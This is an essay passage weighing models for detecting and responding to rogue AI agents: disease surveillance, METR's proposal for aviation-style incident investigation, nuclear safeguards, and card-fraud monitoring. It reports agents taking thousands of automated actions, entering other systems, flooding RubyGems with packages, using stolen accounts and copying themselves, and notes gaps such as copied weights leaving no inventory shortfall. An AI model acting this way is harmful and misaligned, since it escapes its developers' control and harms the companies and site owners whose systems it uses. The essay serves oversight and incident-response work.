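Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That averages almost five a minute. At that rate, the agents could have taken about 7,000 more actions if a company had waited 24 hours to file a report.

A rogue AI's speed disrupts the notification and response steps most. Software has to cut off access or pause a run automatically, and people can investigate afterwards. Automatic shutdowns will sometimes interrupt harmless work, so a developer might use them only for actions that are hard to undo, such as entering another company's system.

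Slower reporting is still useful. Agents were active on DseWiki in May and June, so weekly counts of suspicious edits could have exposed them while they were still active. Finding out whether rogue agents are becoming more common also takes months of data, however quickly each incident unfolds.

### Accident investigation, nuclear safeguards and fraud monitoring

A critic could conclude from these differences that disease surveillance is the wrong model and that aviation accident investigation fits better, because rogue agents come from identifiable companies and leave detailed logs. Under international rules, aviation investigators look for causes rather than assign blame. They use flight recorders, and they aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year.

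METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants something similar for serious AI incidents. Independent researchers would interview staff, read complete transcripts and rerun the models in similar situations. They would also search the training data for signs that it had rewarded the behaviour involved. In the most thorough version, they would retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

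An accident investigation would explain an incident far better than a surveillance report could, but it starts only after someone knows the incident has happened. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas outsiders took four months to connect the flood of RubyGems packages to AI agents. Investigators also have to choose their cases, since METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers by May 2026. METR's proposal asks companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst, so it depends on a kind of surveillance.

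Nuclear safeguards offer a way to verify what an AI developer reports. International inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The method works because nuclear material is scarce and removing any of it leaves a shortfall. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

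Hardware is also much harder to track than plutonium. The Toronto worm's model fits on a single processor, and Guan and colleagues write that millions of suitable processors have shipped. Safeguards could still help with the strongest unreleased models, which only a few companies hold. Inspectors could check who had accessed the weights and whether large data centres were running what their owners had declared.

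Fraud monitoring copes best with threats that move fast and adapt. A bank's software scores a card payment for fraud risk before approving it, and can block the payment or ask the customer to confirm it. Customers later dispute charges they did not make, and the bank uses those disputes to keep updating its software as criminals change their methods.

A self-sustaining agent would need accounts, access keys and computing power, and the companies that provide them already look for fraud. Blocking a stolen account would lower the agent's chance of adding a copy, and closing the account later would cause more of its copies to be lost. Fraud detection is probably a better template than disease surveillance for finding such agents.

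Card-fraud monitoring is a weaker template for measuring how common rogue agents are. Cardholders check their statements, but the owner of a small website may never learn that a visitor was a rogue agent, so the monitoring software would get fewer corrections. Each company also sees only its own customers. To track whether rogue agents were becoming more common, the companies would have to agree on a case definition, remove duplicates and report how much activity they had searched, as health agencies do with disease.
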